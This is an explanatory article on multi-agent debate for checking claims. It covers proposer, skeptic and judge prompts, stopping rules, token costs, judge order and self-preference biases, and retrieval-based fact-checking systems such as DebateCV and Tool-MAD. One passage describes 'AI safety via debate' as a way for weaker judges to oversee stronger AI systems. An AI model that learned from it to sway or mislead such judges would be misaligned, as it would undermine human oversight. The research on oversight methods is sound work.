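# Multi-agent debate for checking claims: proposer, skeptic and judge, and when to stop

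## What is debate between models meant to add to a single answer?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, argue over a question before the system returns an answer. When the debate is used to check claims, one model (the proposer) states and defends a claim, a second (the skeptic) looks for faults in the claim or its defence, and a third (the judge) reads the exchange and gives a verdict. A round is one pass through this process, with every debater speaking once. After each round, a stopping rule determines whether to continue. A debate costs several times as much as asking one model once, so it matters what it adds to a single answer.

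### Checking a claim

Checking a claim means comparing it with evidence and choosing one of a few verdicts. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims and label each against Wikipedia as supported, refuted or not enough information. "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" is supported, but showing this takes two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's population rank. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is refuted because Kauai is in Hawaii. The third verdict is harder to apply. The guidelines told annotators to use it for "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

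Claims from politics and the news are messier. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 of them from 50 fact-checking organisations and added a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which covers statements that are technically true but mislead by what they leave out. When a second set of annotators redid 100 of the claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a flawless checking method would therefore probably disagree with some of the dataset's verdicts.

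### Why one fluent answer is not enough

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is a single call, with one request and one reply. The model writes the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. A likely continuation is usually well phrased, but it isn't necessarily true.

Training makes this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess, like students in a hard exam, because the usual training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

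Newer models still make things up. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of reading Indian outpatient prescriptions, GPT-5.6 invented about 2.95 entries per run and Claude Opus 5 about 3.69. Some of these were medicines, and a reader can't tell an invented medicine from a real one by its wording.

### The cheaper remedies

Most alternatives to debate are simpler. The oldest is to have the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" that do this without prompting. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, measured the effect by switching off the thinking phase on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 95.5 percent and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9 to 95.4 percent. Thinking therefore removed more than half of the errors each model made without it, and it still takes only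 one call.

Self-consistency, which uses more compute, asks the same model the same question several times independently and takes the most common answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a word problem in which a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. Suppose five calls return 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595. The answer 595 wins with three votes, and the two wrong answers get only one vote each because they differ.

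Voting over several calls works better when their wrong answers differ. If each call is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, at least three of five are right with probability 0.68. If each is right with probability 0.4 and the wrong calls all give the same answer, the vote is right with probability 0.32, worse than a single call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when wrong answers differ, the correct one can get the most votes even if each call is right with probability only 0.3.

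Early models mostly didn't repeat the same wrong answer across samples, so voting helped them. The same guide gives the classic result for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. On grade-school maths problems, a vote over 40 samples raised its accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Stronger models gain less from voting. In Ku's tests, a five-sample vote changed each frontier model's accuracy by less than two percentage points on the larger question set, and GPT-5 recovered 18 of 1,037 questions. When these models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong letter all five times. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that the gains from extra samples level off early. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting can hurt small models on hard science problems, because if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only add votes for it.

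Voting, then, removes random error and leaves repeated error where it was. To get at repeated error, something has to look at the reasoning.

### Self-review and "degeneration of thought"

The obvious way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model to find the mistakes. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) argued that this tends to fail because of what they called "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer was wrong from the start.

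One example is a puzzle about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of B without slipping. How many times does A turn? The correct answer is 4, because the ratio of the circumferences gives three turns and the trip around B adds one more. The model answered 3. When prompted to reflect, it answered 3 again, with a statement that it had understood the problem, used the right formula and calculated correctly. On 200 trick questions of this kind, self-review raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 26.0 to 27.5 percent.

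Liang and colleagues suggest three causes: biases picked up in training, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback. These seem closer to a description of human stubbornness than to an explanation of a mechanism. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests the problem more precisely by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and counting how often the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers in 80 cases out of 100 when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the error is its own, would have a "blind spot" of 65 percent (one minus 28/80). The average across 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent.

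This is about the best evidence there is for bringing in a second model, because the model could correct the error but did so far more often in someone else's text than in its own. But two of Tsui's other results give reason for caution. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent without a second model. And when Tsui took mistakes that models had made by themselves and presented them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

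*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating the faulty step, and producing a corrected solution. The weaker models it tested fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the strongest one, and the paper's hypothesis is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. If that is right, a casual second look won't find the errors that remain in a strong model's answer.

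### The hope, and a limit on it

Debate is meant to improve on a single answer by giving a separate skeptic the job of detecting and locating errors. The skeptic is instructed to find fault and has no earlier answer of its own to defend. The proposer then has to answer specific objections instead of a vague request to check its work. The judge can decide based on the arguments, which may be easier than solving the problem from scratch.

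*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a short argument for a limit on what debate can achieve. If every debater reads the same prompt, each message depends only on that prompt, the earlier messages and random choices that carry no information about the right answer. The debate therefore adds no information about the answer beyond what the prompt already contained, and an ideal reader who had the prompt would gain nothing from reading the transcript.

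Real models, unlike ideal readers, miss things in their prompts, and more computation helps them find some of what they missed. Debate and drawing more samples both use more computation, and the argument gives no reason to expect debate to work better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which exchange between models could add something more: the debaters hold different pieces of evidence, an outside tool checks their proposals (for instance, by running code), or the models make different mistakes.

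The last condition is why the make-up of the team matters. A homogeneous team runs every role on the same model, while a heterogeneous team mixes models in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate set-ups and found homogeneous teams in 81.5 percent of the set-ups and heterogeneous teams in 27.8 percent (some tried both). Researchers have a decent reason to keep the model fixed, since doing so isolates the effect of the debate, but it also means that most of the literature tests debate among copies that may well share their blind spots.

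### Two purposes and two formats

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two research programmes that use the word "debate". The older one is about oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two strong AI systems argue before a weaker human judge who could not produce or verify the answer alone. The proposal rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debate succeeds if it makes the judge right more often, even if the debaters learn nothing from each other.

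The newer programme, which dates from 2023, aims to get better answers from the models themselves. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that it is also called "multi-agent deliberation". No participant has to be weaker than the others, and the debate succeeds if the final answer is right more often than the same models could have managed some other way. A good result in one programme is weak evidence about the other, because debate could help an uninformed judge and still be a poor way for a model to do arithmetic.

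In fixed-role debate, the proposer defends the claim, the skeptic attacks it and the judge decides, regardless of what each model would have answered alone. In a panel, such as the system of Du and colleagues, no model is assigned a side. Several models answer independently, read each other's answers and may revise their own. The panel must then combine its final answers into one. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that most systems do this by majority vote, a judge or consensus. Motger and colleagues found a judge in only 38.4 percent of set-ups. They don't count it as debate when a model reviews its own work or when feedback between two models runs only one way.

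### What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers measure the cost of a debate in calls or in tokens, and the two can come apart badly. Three debaters over three rounds make nine calls. But from the second round on, each debater also reads what the other two have just written, and those words count as tokens as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the conversion. A panel of K debaters over T rounds costs as many tokens as

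KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model wrote itself, as opposed to the prompt. With three debaters, three rounds and r at one half, that comes to 9 + 2 × 6 × 0.5, or 15 samples. If each debater rereads all the earlier rounds, it comes to 22.5.

A matched budget is a comparison in which debate and its rival use the same number of calls or tokens. The figures from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) for one Qwen model on a hard set of exam questions show why it matters:

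| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 57.3% | 253 |
| Single call, prompted to reason at length | 66.7% | 619 |
| Self-correction, three rounds | 66.7% | 6,170 |
| Debate, three rounds | 60.7% | 17,401 |

Debate scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the plain single call but 6.0 points lower than the longer single call, while using 28 times as many tokens as the longer call. The longer prompt was also worded differently, so its length may not explain the whole improvement. On a hard arithmetic set, the longer prompt made a second model, Ministral, do worse than with its own plain call. Still, looking only at the first and last rows would be misleading.

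Comparing debate with voting can reverse a result in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi revisited results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, covering 14 pairings of model and benchmark. Five debaters over two rounds averaged 71.5 percent, which was better than the 67.0 percent from a single run but worse than the 74.7 percent from a vote over five samples. Those five samples were the debaters' first answers, given before any of them had read the others. The debate had therefore already produced everything the vote needed, and the discussion that followed lowered the average by 3.2 points.

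*PACE* turns this into a two-part rule. Debate gets credit for a gain only if it beats an alternative that used at least as much compute. An alternative that does as well with no more compute is enough to rule the gain out. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) illustrates the second part. Across 23 small models, three debaters over three rounds beat a single call by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks where there was room to improve. Voting over nine independent samples erased that advantage on two of the tasks and beat debate by 2.3 points on the third. Both methods made the same number of calls, but debate used more tokens because the debaters reread a growing transcript, so the comparison if anything favored debate.

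When debate is used for oversight, the test is instead whether the judge does better than before the debate, and better than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' opinions beforehand for this reason. After consultancy, their accuracy was about where it started, at 48.75 percent compared with 51.25 percent before. Debate improved human judgments, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

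## How does the loop of proposer, skeptic and judge run?

In the basic loop, the judge decides after each round whether to rule or order another round. If the debate reaches its round cap (the maximum number of rounds), the judge has to rule on what the debaters have said by then.

```
input: claim C with its context, round cap M

H = [C]                       # transcript
for round = 1 to M:
    H = H + proposer(H)       # defends C, answers objections
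    H = H + skeptic(H)        # attacks C or its defence
    if judge_decides(H):      # is there a solution yet?
        break                 # if not, another round
return judge_extracts(H)      # final verdict
```

Apart from the names, this is the algorithm in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, which Liang and colleagues ran mainly on GPT-3.5 in 2023. The two judge functions are two modes of one model. In the discriminative mode, the judge reads the transcript after each round and decides whether the debate has reached a correct solution. If it has, the debate ends. Otherwise, the debaters go another round. In the extractive mode, the judge reads the whole transcript and states the final answer. This mode matters most when the debate reaches the round limit without the judge accepting a solution, because the system still needs an answer.

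A verdict forced at the cap deserves less trust than one the judge chose to give, because the judge has just ruled that the debate had not produced a solution. Users can't tell the two apart if the system returns only the answer, so recording how each debate ended is useful.

Small coding choices also affect how many rounds run. In the pseudocode of the paper's first version, the round counter starts at zero and the loop continues while the counter is at most M, so a cap of three would allow four rounds. AgentScope's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a tutorial with running code for the same loop, merges the two modes by having the judge fill in a form after each round that records whether the debate is finished and, if so, the correct answer. The tutorial's loop has no cap, so if the judge never marks the debate as finished, the program keeps calling models until someone stops it.

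Some systems give the judge a smaller role. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, two debaters talk until they agree, and the judge decides only if they still disagree at the round limit. Other systems use measured signals or statistical tests to decide when to stop the debate.

### What the prompts tell each role

Liang and colleagues use short prompts. They give both debaters the question, welcome them to a debate competition, and tell them it is "not necessary to fully agree with each other's perspectives" because the aim is to find the correct answer. The proposer is told only to speak for the affirmative side. The skeptic must disagree with the proposer and give both reasons and an answer, so the judge has an alternative to choose if it rejects the claim. At the end of each round, the judge must evaluate both answers and decide which is correct.

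*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) runs three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different instructions for checking a claim against evidence. The skeptic looks for contradictions, unsupported parts of the claim and incomplete evidence. If the claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, such a skeptic should object when the evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County but gives no population ranking. The advocate, who plays the proposer's part, accepts paraphrase and direct inference as support. A "domain expert" checks that the evidence covers the claim's names, quantities and relations. The judge is a fixed set of rules, not a language model. The skeptic has a veto, but the rules check for a majority first, so the skeptic can't overrule the other two agents when both find the claim supported.

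Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, modeled their debate on a courtroom instead. Their plaintiff always argues "yes", their defendant always argues "no", and the prompts forbid both from fabricating facts. The judge's prompt discloses that the two sides argue assigned positions, and it instructs the judge to evaluate the question independently before sorting the arguments into sound and weak ones. Disclosing the assignments seems sensible, because a judge who doesn't know that the defendant would have said "no" regardless might count that "no" as evidence.

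In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate describes a student essay's strengths, a skeptic describes its weaknesses, and neither may propose a score. The judge scores the essay after reading both descriptions.

Prompts also differ in how adversarial they make the debaters. In the oversight experiment of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the prompt makes winning the primary objective and forbids the debaters to concede. Agreement between them therefore can't end the debate, which runs for a fixed three rounds.

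In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), the defender can refute, concede or defer each objection. The judge then rules on that objection alone, finding the critique valid, the rebuttal valid or the point unresolved. If the critique is valid, the defender must weaken part of its position. If the point is unresolved, it is recorded as an uncertainty. A reader learns much more from these rulings than from the name of a winner, but they take more model calls.

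Their experiments show that the judge's instructions can change which debater the judge favors. On the question "Does free will exist?", a judge scoring arguments only on logic favored the empiricist debater, while a judge scoring them only on ethics favored the one who believed in the supernatural, although the arguments were similar. Free will has no agreed answer, so neither judge was demonstrably wrong. Evidence constrains the judge more when the claim is factual, but the wording of the judge's prompt is still part of the method.

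### What each role sees

In Liang and colleagues' loop the debaters speak one at a time, and each reads everything the debaters have said so far.

| Role | Reads in round 1 | Reads in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | the question | the question and 2 turns |
| Skeptic | the question and 1 turn | the question and 3 turns |
| Judge | the question and 2 turns | the question and 4 turns |

In AgentScope's version, the debaters can't see the judge's messages. A skeptic who goes into a second round therefore knows that the judge wasn't satisfied but not why. Showing the debaters the judge's reasons might focus the next round, but it would also encourage them to tailor their arguments to the judge.

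Among the 151 set-ups that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 86.1 percent pass turns on word for word and 94.7 percent limit the debaters' memory to the current debate. Judges usually read the full log, though a few designs give them only a summary. The order of speaking varies more, with debaters taking turns in 42.4 percent of the set-ups and speaking simultaneously in 47.0 percent. Simultaneous debaters can't reply to each other until round two, so a one-round debate of that kind contains no rebuttal.

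### A worked example: three revolutions or four?

The rolling-circles puzzle shows how the loop handles a false claim. The claim is that circle A makes three revolutions as it rolls once around circle B, whose radius is three times as large.

The proposer defends the claim of "three revolutions" with a calculation. If A has radius r, its circumference is 2πr and B's is 6πr, and 6πr divided by 2πr is 3. The skeptic objects that this leaves out the turn A gains from going around B, so the total is four. After further exchanges, the judge sides with the skeptic, and "four" replaces the refuted claim.

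Four is correct. The centre of A travels around a circle of radius 3r + r = 4r, a distance of 8πr. A circle rolling without slipping turns once for every 2πr its centre travels, so A turns 8πr / 2πr = 4 times. Rolling one coin around another of the same size also shows that the proposer's method is wrong, because the coin turns twice and the method predicts one turn.

The judge reached the right verdict but explained it incorrectly. It faulted the proposer for counting only the rotation around B, which was the part the proposer had left out. Judges can evidently reach the right answer without following the argument.

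AgentScope's tutorial includes a run of the same puzzle on Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This time the proposer immediately gave the correct answer, four, using the 8πr calculation. The skeptic, which had been told to disagree, accepted the calculation but still argued for three, making a confused point about curvature. The judge ruled for four after one round, noting that the length of the path already accounted for the curvature. The puzzle is famous (it appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, without the right answer among the options), so Qwen-Max may have learned the answer in training.

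The run is a single example, but fixed roles cause the same problem in general. The developer writes the skeptic's prompt before anyone knows whether the claim is true, so the skeptic has to invent an objection when it is. The judge must therefore be able to reject bad objections as well as accept good ones.

### What Liang and colleagues found in 2023

Another of Liang and colleagues' 200 trick questions asks for Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3. The answer is 1.5 metres per second, because she spends three times as long going up, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and answer 2.

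| Method | Accuracy on 200 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single call | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 37.0% |
| GPT-4, single call | 51.0% |

Debate produced 15 more correct answers than self-consistency. It closed less than half of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so switching to GPT-4 would have helped more than adding a debate.

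The other main test was translation from Chinese, with professional translators rating the results from 1 to 5. On 200 sentences containing an ambiguous word, debate raised GPT-3.5's rating from 3.14 to 3.78, above GPT-4's 3.41. On 350 sentences with ambiguous syntax that the context resolves, debate made little difference (3.57 to 3.67).

In one of the translation debates, the judge ordered a second round. The source sentence literally means eating up an enemy division. The proposer translated it literally, and the skeptic preferred "eliminate". After the first round, the judge found both arguments valid and had no clear preference. In the second, the skeptic pointed out that the phrase means complete destruction in military Chinese, and the judge ruled for "eliminate".

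Most debates ended after one round, although the cap was three, and the longer ones tended to involve harder sentences. Liang and colleagues also took away the judge's power to stop and ran the debate for a set number of rounds. The best set length was one round, as measured by COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and further rounds made the translations worse. Even the one-round debates scored below those that the judge could end when it chose, so the judge's decisions about when to stop helped on this task, beyond the benefit of keeping debates short.

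Steging and colleagues tried something similar in 2026 with GPT-5-mini, but let the proposer decide when to stop. One agent defends an answer against a set of critics, all played by a second model. On questions about privacy policies, debates that the proposer could end scored 86.7 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. Debates fixed at one, two and three rounds scored 87.7, 88.6 and 87.2. With 250 questions, these differences are too small to rank the options, but there is no sign that letting a debater choose the stopping point helps.

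Liang and colleagues also varied the level of disagreement, using four prompts that ranged from requiring agreement on every point to requiring disagreement on every point. The default prompt, which said only that full agreement wasn't necessary, worked better than either extreme. Under the prompt that demanded the most disagreement, the debaters opposed each other 98.8 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues suspect that such debates become more about winning than about finding the answer. A simpler explanation might be that a skeptic who has to dispute everything also disputes what is correct, which leaves the judge with more unfounded objections to sort through.

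They also used a weaker model, Vicuna-13b, for some of the roles. GPT-3.5 debaters with a Vicuna judge scored 3.47, while Vicuna debaters with a GPT-3.5 judge scored 3.25. The stronger model helped more as a debater than as a judge, probably because a judge that mostly chooses between two translations can't do much better than the ones it gets.

The gains haven't carried over well to a newer model. Steging and colleagues' courtroom loop, also on GPT-5-mini, used four calls per question where the baseline used one. Across 1,250 yes-or-no questions, mostly legal, its average score was within 1.5 points of the baseline's. When the two gave different answers, the courtroom loop was right 47.0 percent of the time, so the debate was about as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse.

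### Which side did the judge favour?

Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose each side in 200 translation debates. Only the first version of their paper includes the table row for a GPT-3.5 judge with two different debaters.

| Judge | Proposer | Skeptic | Proposer wins | Skeptic wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
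| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 78 | 114 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When all three roles ran on the same model, the skeptic won more often. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the method works as intended, since the proposer tends to give the tempting wrong answer and the skeptic corrects it. But the skeptic always spoke last, and *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to pick the side that spoke last as the winner. Some of the skeptic's wins may therefore have come from speaking last, and we can't tell from the win counts alone how many.

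The GPT-4 judge also favored whichever side ran on GPT-4, which Liang and colleagues took as a bias towards its own model. But GPT-4 was the better translator, so a fair judge would have favored it too. The third and fourth rows are more informative because they have the same debaters and differ only in the judge. GPT-4's side won 114 times under the GPT-3.5 judge and 136 times under the GPT-4 judge. The 22 extra wins could reflect self-preference, or GPT-4 could have been better at recognising a good translation. Telling which would require knowing which of the winning translations were correct. Liang and colleagues advise using either one model for every role or a judge that differs from both debaters, which is reasonable in either case.

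Newer judges are still sensitive to order. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, eight judge models significantly favored one position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant preference for the first or second party, but reversing the order changed its result in 18.1 percent of trials. Random variation is unlikely to explain all of these changes, because the same model gave its most common answer 97.0 percent of the time when it had no arguments to read. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries. Swapping the summaries flipped the verdict in 24 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

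When a judge compares two independent texts, the usual remedy for order bias is to ask it twice, once in each order, and trust only verdicts that stay the same. Debates are harder to swap because the skeptic is replying to the proposer, so the transcript makes little sense in reverse. A proper check needs a second debate in which the skeptic opens, which doubles the computation in everyday use. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses such mirrored debates to isolate the effect of speaking order, with the models and questions held fixed.

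### What each extra round costs

A round always takes three calls, but later rounds cost more than earlier ones because everyone rereads a longer transcript. Suppose the question, including the claim and the instructions, takes q tokens, and each debater's turn takes m tokens. In round r, the proposer reads the question and 2r − 2 earlier turns, the skeptic reads the question and 2r − 1 turns, and the judge reads the question and 2r turns. Together they read

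3q + (6r − 3)m

tokens. Adding this up from round 1 to round R gives

3qR + 3mR².

The part that comes from rereading the question grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the part that comes from rereading the debate grows with its square. For a question of 500 tokens and turns of 300 tokens:

| Rounds | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,400 | 900 |
| 3 | 9 | 12,600 | 2,700 |
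| 5 | 15 | 30,000 | 4,500 |

The last column assumes that the judge writes as much as a debater. Going from three rounds to five adds 17,400 tokens of reading, more than the first three rounds combined.

The formula is exact if no agent rereads the judge's messages and the judge rules and answers in the same call. If the rulings also take 300 tokens each and join the shared transcript, five rounds require 39,000 tokens of reading instead of 30,000. A separate call to extract the answer after round five adds 3,500. Summarising earlier rounds reduces the total but can lose a detail that matters. Providers tend to charge less for tokens read than for tokens written, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

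Liang and colleagues reported that models wrote 2.46 times as many tokens in a debate as in a single step-by-step answer. That figure excludes the tokens the models read, which increase faster. Motger and colleagues found that researchers rarely report accuracy together with token use or running time.

By the same arithmetic, having the judge rule after every round saves tokens if enough debates end early. Three rounds require 9,800 tokens of reading with one ruling at the end and 12,600 with a ruling after each round, but a debate that stops after round one requires only 2,400. If every debate ends after either one round or three, ruling after each round saves tokens once about 27 percent of debates end after one. In Liang and colleagues' translation tests, more than half of debates ended after one round.

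Long transcripts can also make the answer worse. When Liang and colleagues raised the number of debaters from two to three and then four, translation ratings fell from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49. They read about a tenth of the debates and found that the debaters tended to forget each other's views and that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer. Current models handle long texts much better than GPT-3.5 did, so the decline may be smaller today, but the models still have to process the extra text.

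## How do fact-checking systems bring evidence into the debate?

Fact-checking systems give the debaters documents to argue from, because the models may not know the facts needed to check a claim. Two debaters can solve the rolling-circles puzzle by reasoning, since the question contains everything they need. But if they are checking a claim about Nigeria's urban population and neither knows the current figure, or both remember an old one, further rounds only improve the wording of their guesses.

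The standard technique is retrieval-augmented generation. A program converts the claim and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's, and puts them in the model's prompt. Some systems find passages with a web search engine instead.

How much the documents help depends on the claim and the model. *Tool-MAD* compared debate from memory with MADKE, a debate system that retrieves documents once, before the first round. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on FEVER's simple Wikipedia claims was 71.0 percent from memory and 72.0 percent with MADKE. On AVeriTeC's political and news claims, it was 36.0 percent from memory and 58.5 percent with MADKE. But with Llama-3.3-70B, MADKE did worse on AVeriTeC than debate from memory (31.0 compared with 39.5 percent), so a model can make poor use of the documents it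 is given.

### One file for both sides

A single model can overlook evidence in its own prompt. HerO, a fact-checking system in which one trained model reads the evidence, rejected the claim that 52 percent of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It relied on a document that gave 36 percent for 2008, although its prompt also contained newer evidence for 52 percent. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate DebateCV, a debate system meant to catch such oversights.

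DebateCV, by He and colleagues, has a proposer, a skeptic and a judge called the moderator. A search program collects the evidence before the debate, and all three models read the same file. The debaters must cite a source for each piece of evidence. After each round, the moderator summarises what was new and notes gaps in either side's case. It ends the debate if a verdict is clear or the debaters are repeating themselves. Otherwise, the debate continues for up to three rounds in total.

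One test claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. HerO and an untrained single model both accepted the claim because parliament had rejected amendments to add this duty. DebateCV's skeptic pointed out that the Act already included it and that the amendments had failed because they were redundant. The moderator correctly refuted the claim.

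He and colleagues tested the system on 500 AVeriTeC claims, once with evidence that human fact-checkers had collected and once with evidence from HerO's search program. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gives the final verdict in every row of the table.

| Method | Human-collected evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, reasoning step by step | 76.8% | 62.4% |
| Majority vote of three | 78.0% | 63.8% |
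| HerO (trained single model) | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| DebateCV, untrained moderator | 66.6% | 53.8% |
| DebateCV, trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.8% |

The trained version beat HerO by 2.6 points on retrieved evidence, or 13 claims out of 500. With documents from a different search program, the lead was 5.8 points. HerO was trained on the same AVeriTeC claims, so that training alone can't explain the difference. Stronger debaters don't explain it either, because accuracy was still 72.6 percent when He and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o-mini debaters with Llama-3.1-8B.

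That is decent but not conclusive evidence that the debate helps, because DebateCV makes several calls where HerO makes one, and the comparison doesn't include a vote over several HerO answers. The quality of the evidence mattered more than the debate. Replacing human-collected documents with retrieved ones lowered the trained system's score by 10.6 points, about four times its lead over HerO.

### Moderators that won't commit

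Without training, the same debate was 8.6 points worse than a single model call on retrieved evidence. The debaters argued competently, but the moderator repeatedly declined to side with either of them. It answered "not enough evidence" for 25.0 percent of the claims that had a different correct verdict, and wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" for 6.3 percent.

He and colleagues suspect conformity, meaning that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The format probably makes this worse, since a skeptic with a fixed role disputes true claims too, and a moderator that gives both sides some credit will judge almost every claim doubtful. The prompt may also contribute, because the moderator must list evidence gaps before giving a verdict.

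The untrained moderator's verdicts were less reliable in longer debates. The moderator was right on 191 of the 277 claims it settled in one round (69 percent), 48 of the 125 that took two (38 percent) and 30 of the 98 that took three (31 percent). The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, since harder claims presumably take longer, but they didn't bring accuracy up to the level of claims settled in one round.

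To train a moderator, He and colleagues needed debates paired with correct verdicts, and no such collection existed. They made one from AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims, which human fact-checkers had already labelled:

1. They ran the untrained system on every claim, using the human-collected evidence, and kept the transcripts.
2. They compared the moderator's verdicts with the human labels and found 936 errors.
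3. For each error, they gave GPT-4o the transcript and the correct verdict and had it explain how the verdict followed from the debate.
4. They trained the moderator to produce the correct verdict and explanation from each transcript.

Most of the improvement came from training on the corrected errors. Training only on debates the moderator had already judged correctly gave 63.0 percent on retrieved evidence, while training only on the corrected ones gave 70.8 percent. Using both gave the 72.8 percent in the table. False "not enough evidence" verdicts fell from 25.0 to 0.4 percent, and the number of debates that went to a third round fell from 98 to 19.

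There are two reasons to be careful with this result. GPT-4o was given the answer before it wrote its explanations, so some may draw a conclusion that the transcript doesn't support. Human raters who checked 50 samples mostly found that the explanations reflected the debates, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. He and colleagues also report false alarms for neutral verdicts, but not how often the trained moderator still gives a neutral verdict when a claim truly lacks evidence. A moderator could get a very low false-alarm rate by almost never giving that verdict.

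Stronger models needed the training less. With GPT-4o as an untrained moderator, debate scored 65.4 percent on retrieved evidence, and a single GPT-4o call scored 63.8 percent. On human-collected evidence, the single call did better, scoring 81.6 percent against 78.8 percent for debate.

### Searching during the debate

Debaters who work from evidence collected in advance, as in DebateCV and *More Debate, Same Evidence*, can't look up answers to questions that come up during the argument. *Tool-MAD* lets the debaters keep searching. One searches an index of Wikipedia and the other searches the live web, and each query returns three documents. After reading the other's answer, a debater can keep its query or write a new one. In a test claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first queries returned only single-season statistics. A later query for his career runs batted in returned the total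 of 1,860, which decided the claim.

Neither debater has a side to defend, and the prompt tells both that the goal is to reach a consensus. The debate stops when they give the same verdict and both answers pass two checks:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of an answer's statements that follow from the documents its debater retrieved, as judged by a model. An answer with three supported statements out of four scores 0.75. The threshold is 0.7.
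- **Answer relevance** measures whether the answer addresses the claim. A model writes questions that the answer could be answering, and the score is their average similarity to the original. The threshold is 0.8.

If the debaters still disagree after three rounds, or agree with scores that are too low, a judge decides from the transcript and the scores. Unlike this description, the published pseudocode adds up each debater's scores over the rounds before comparing them with the thresholds, so a faithfulness of 0.4 in each of two rounds would count as 0.8 and pass.

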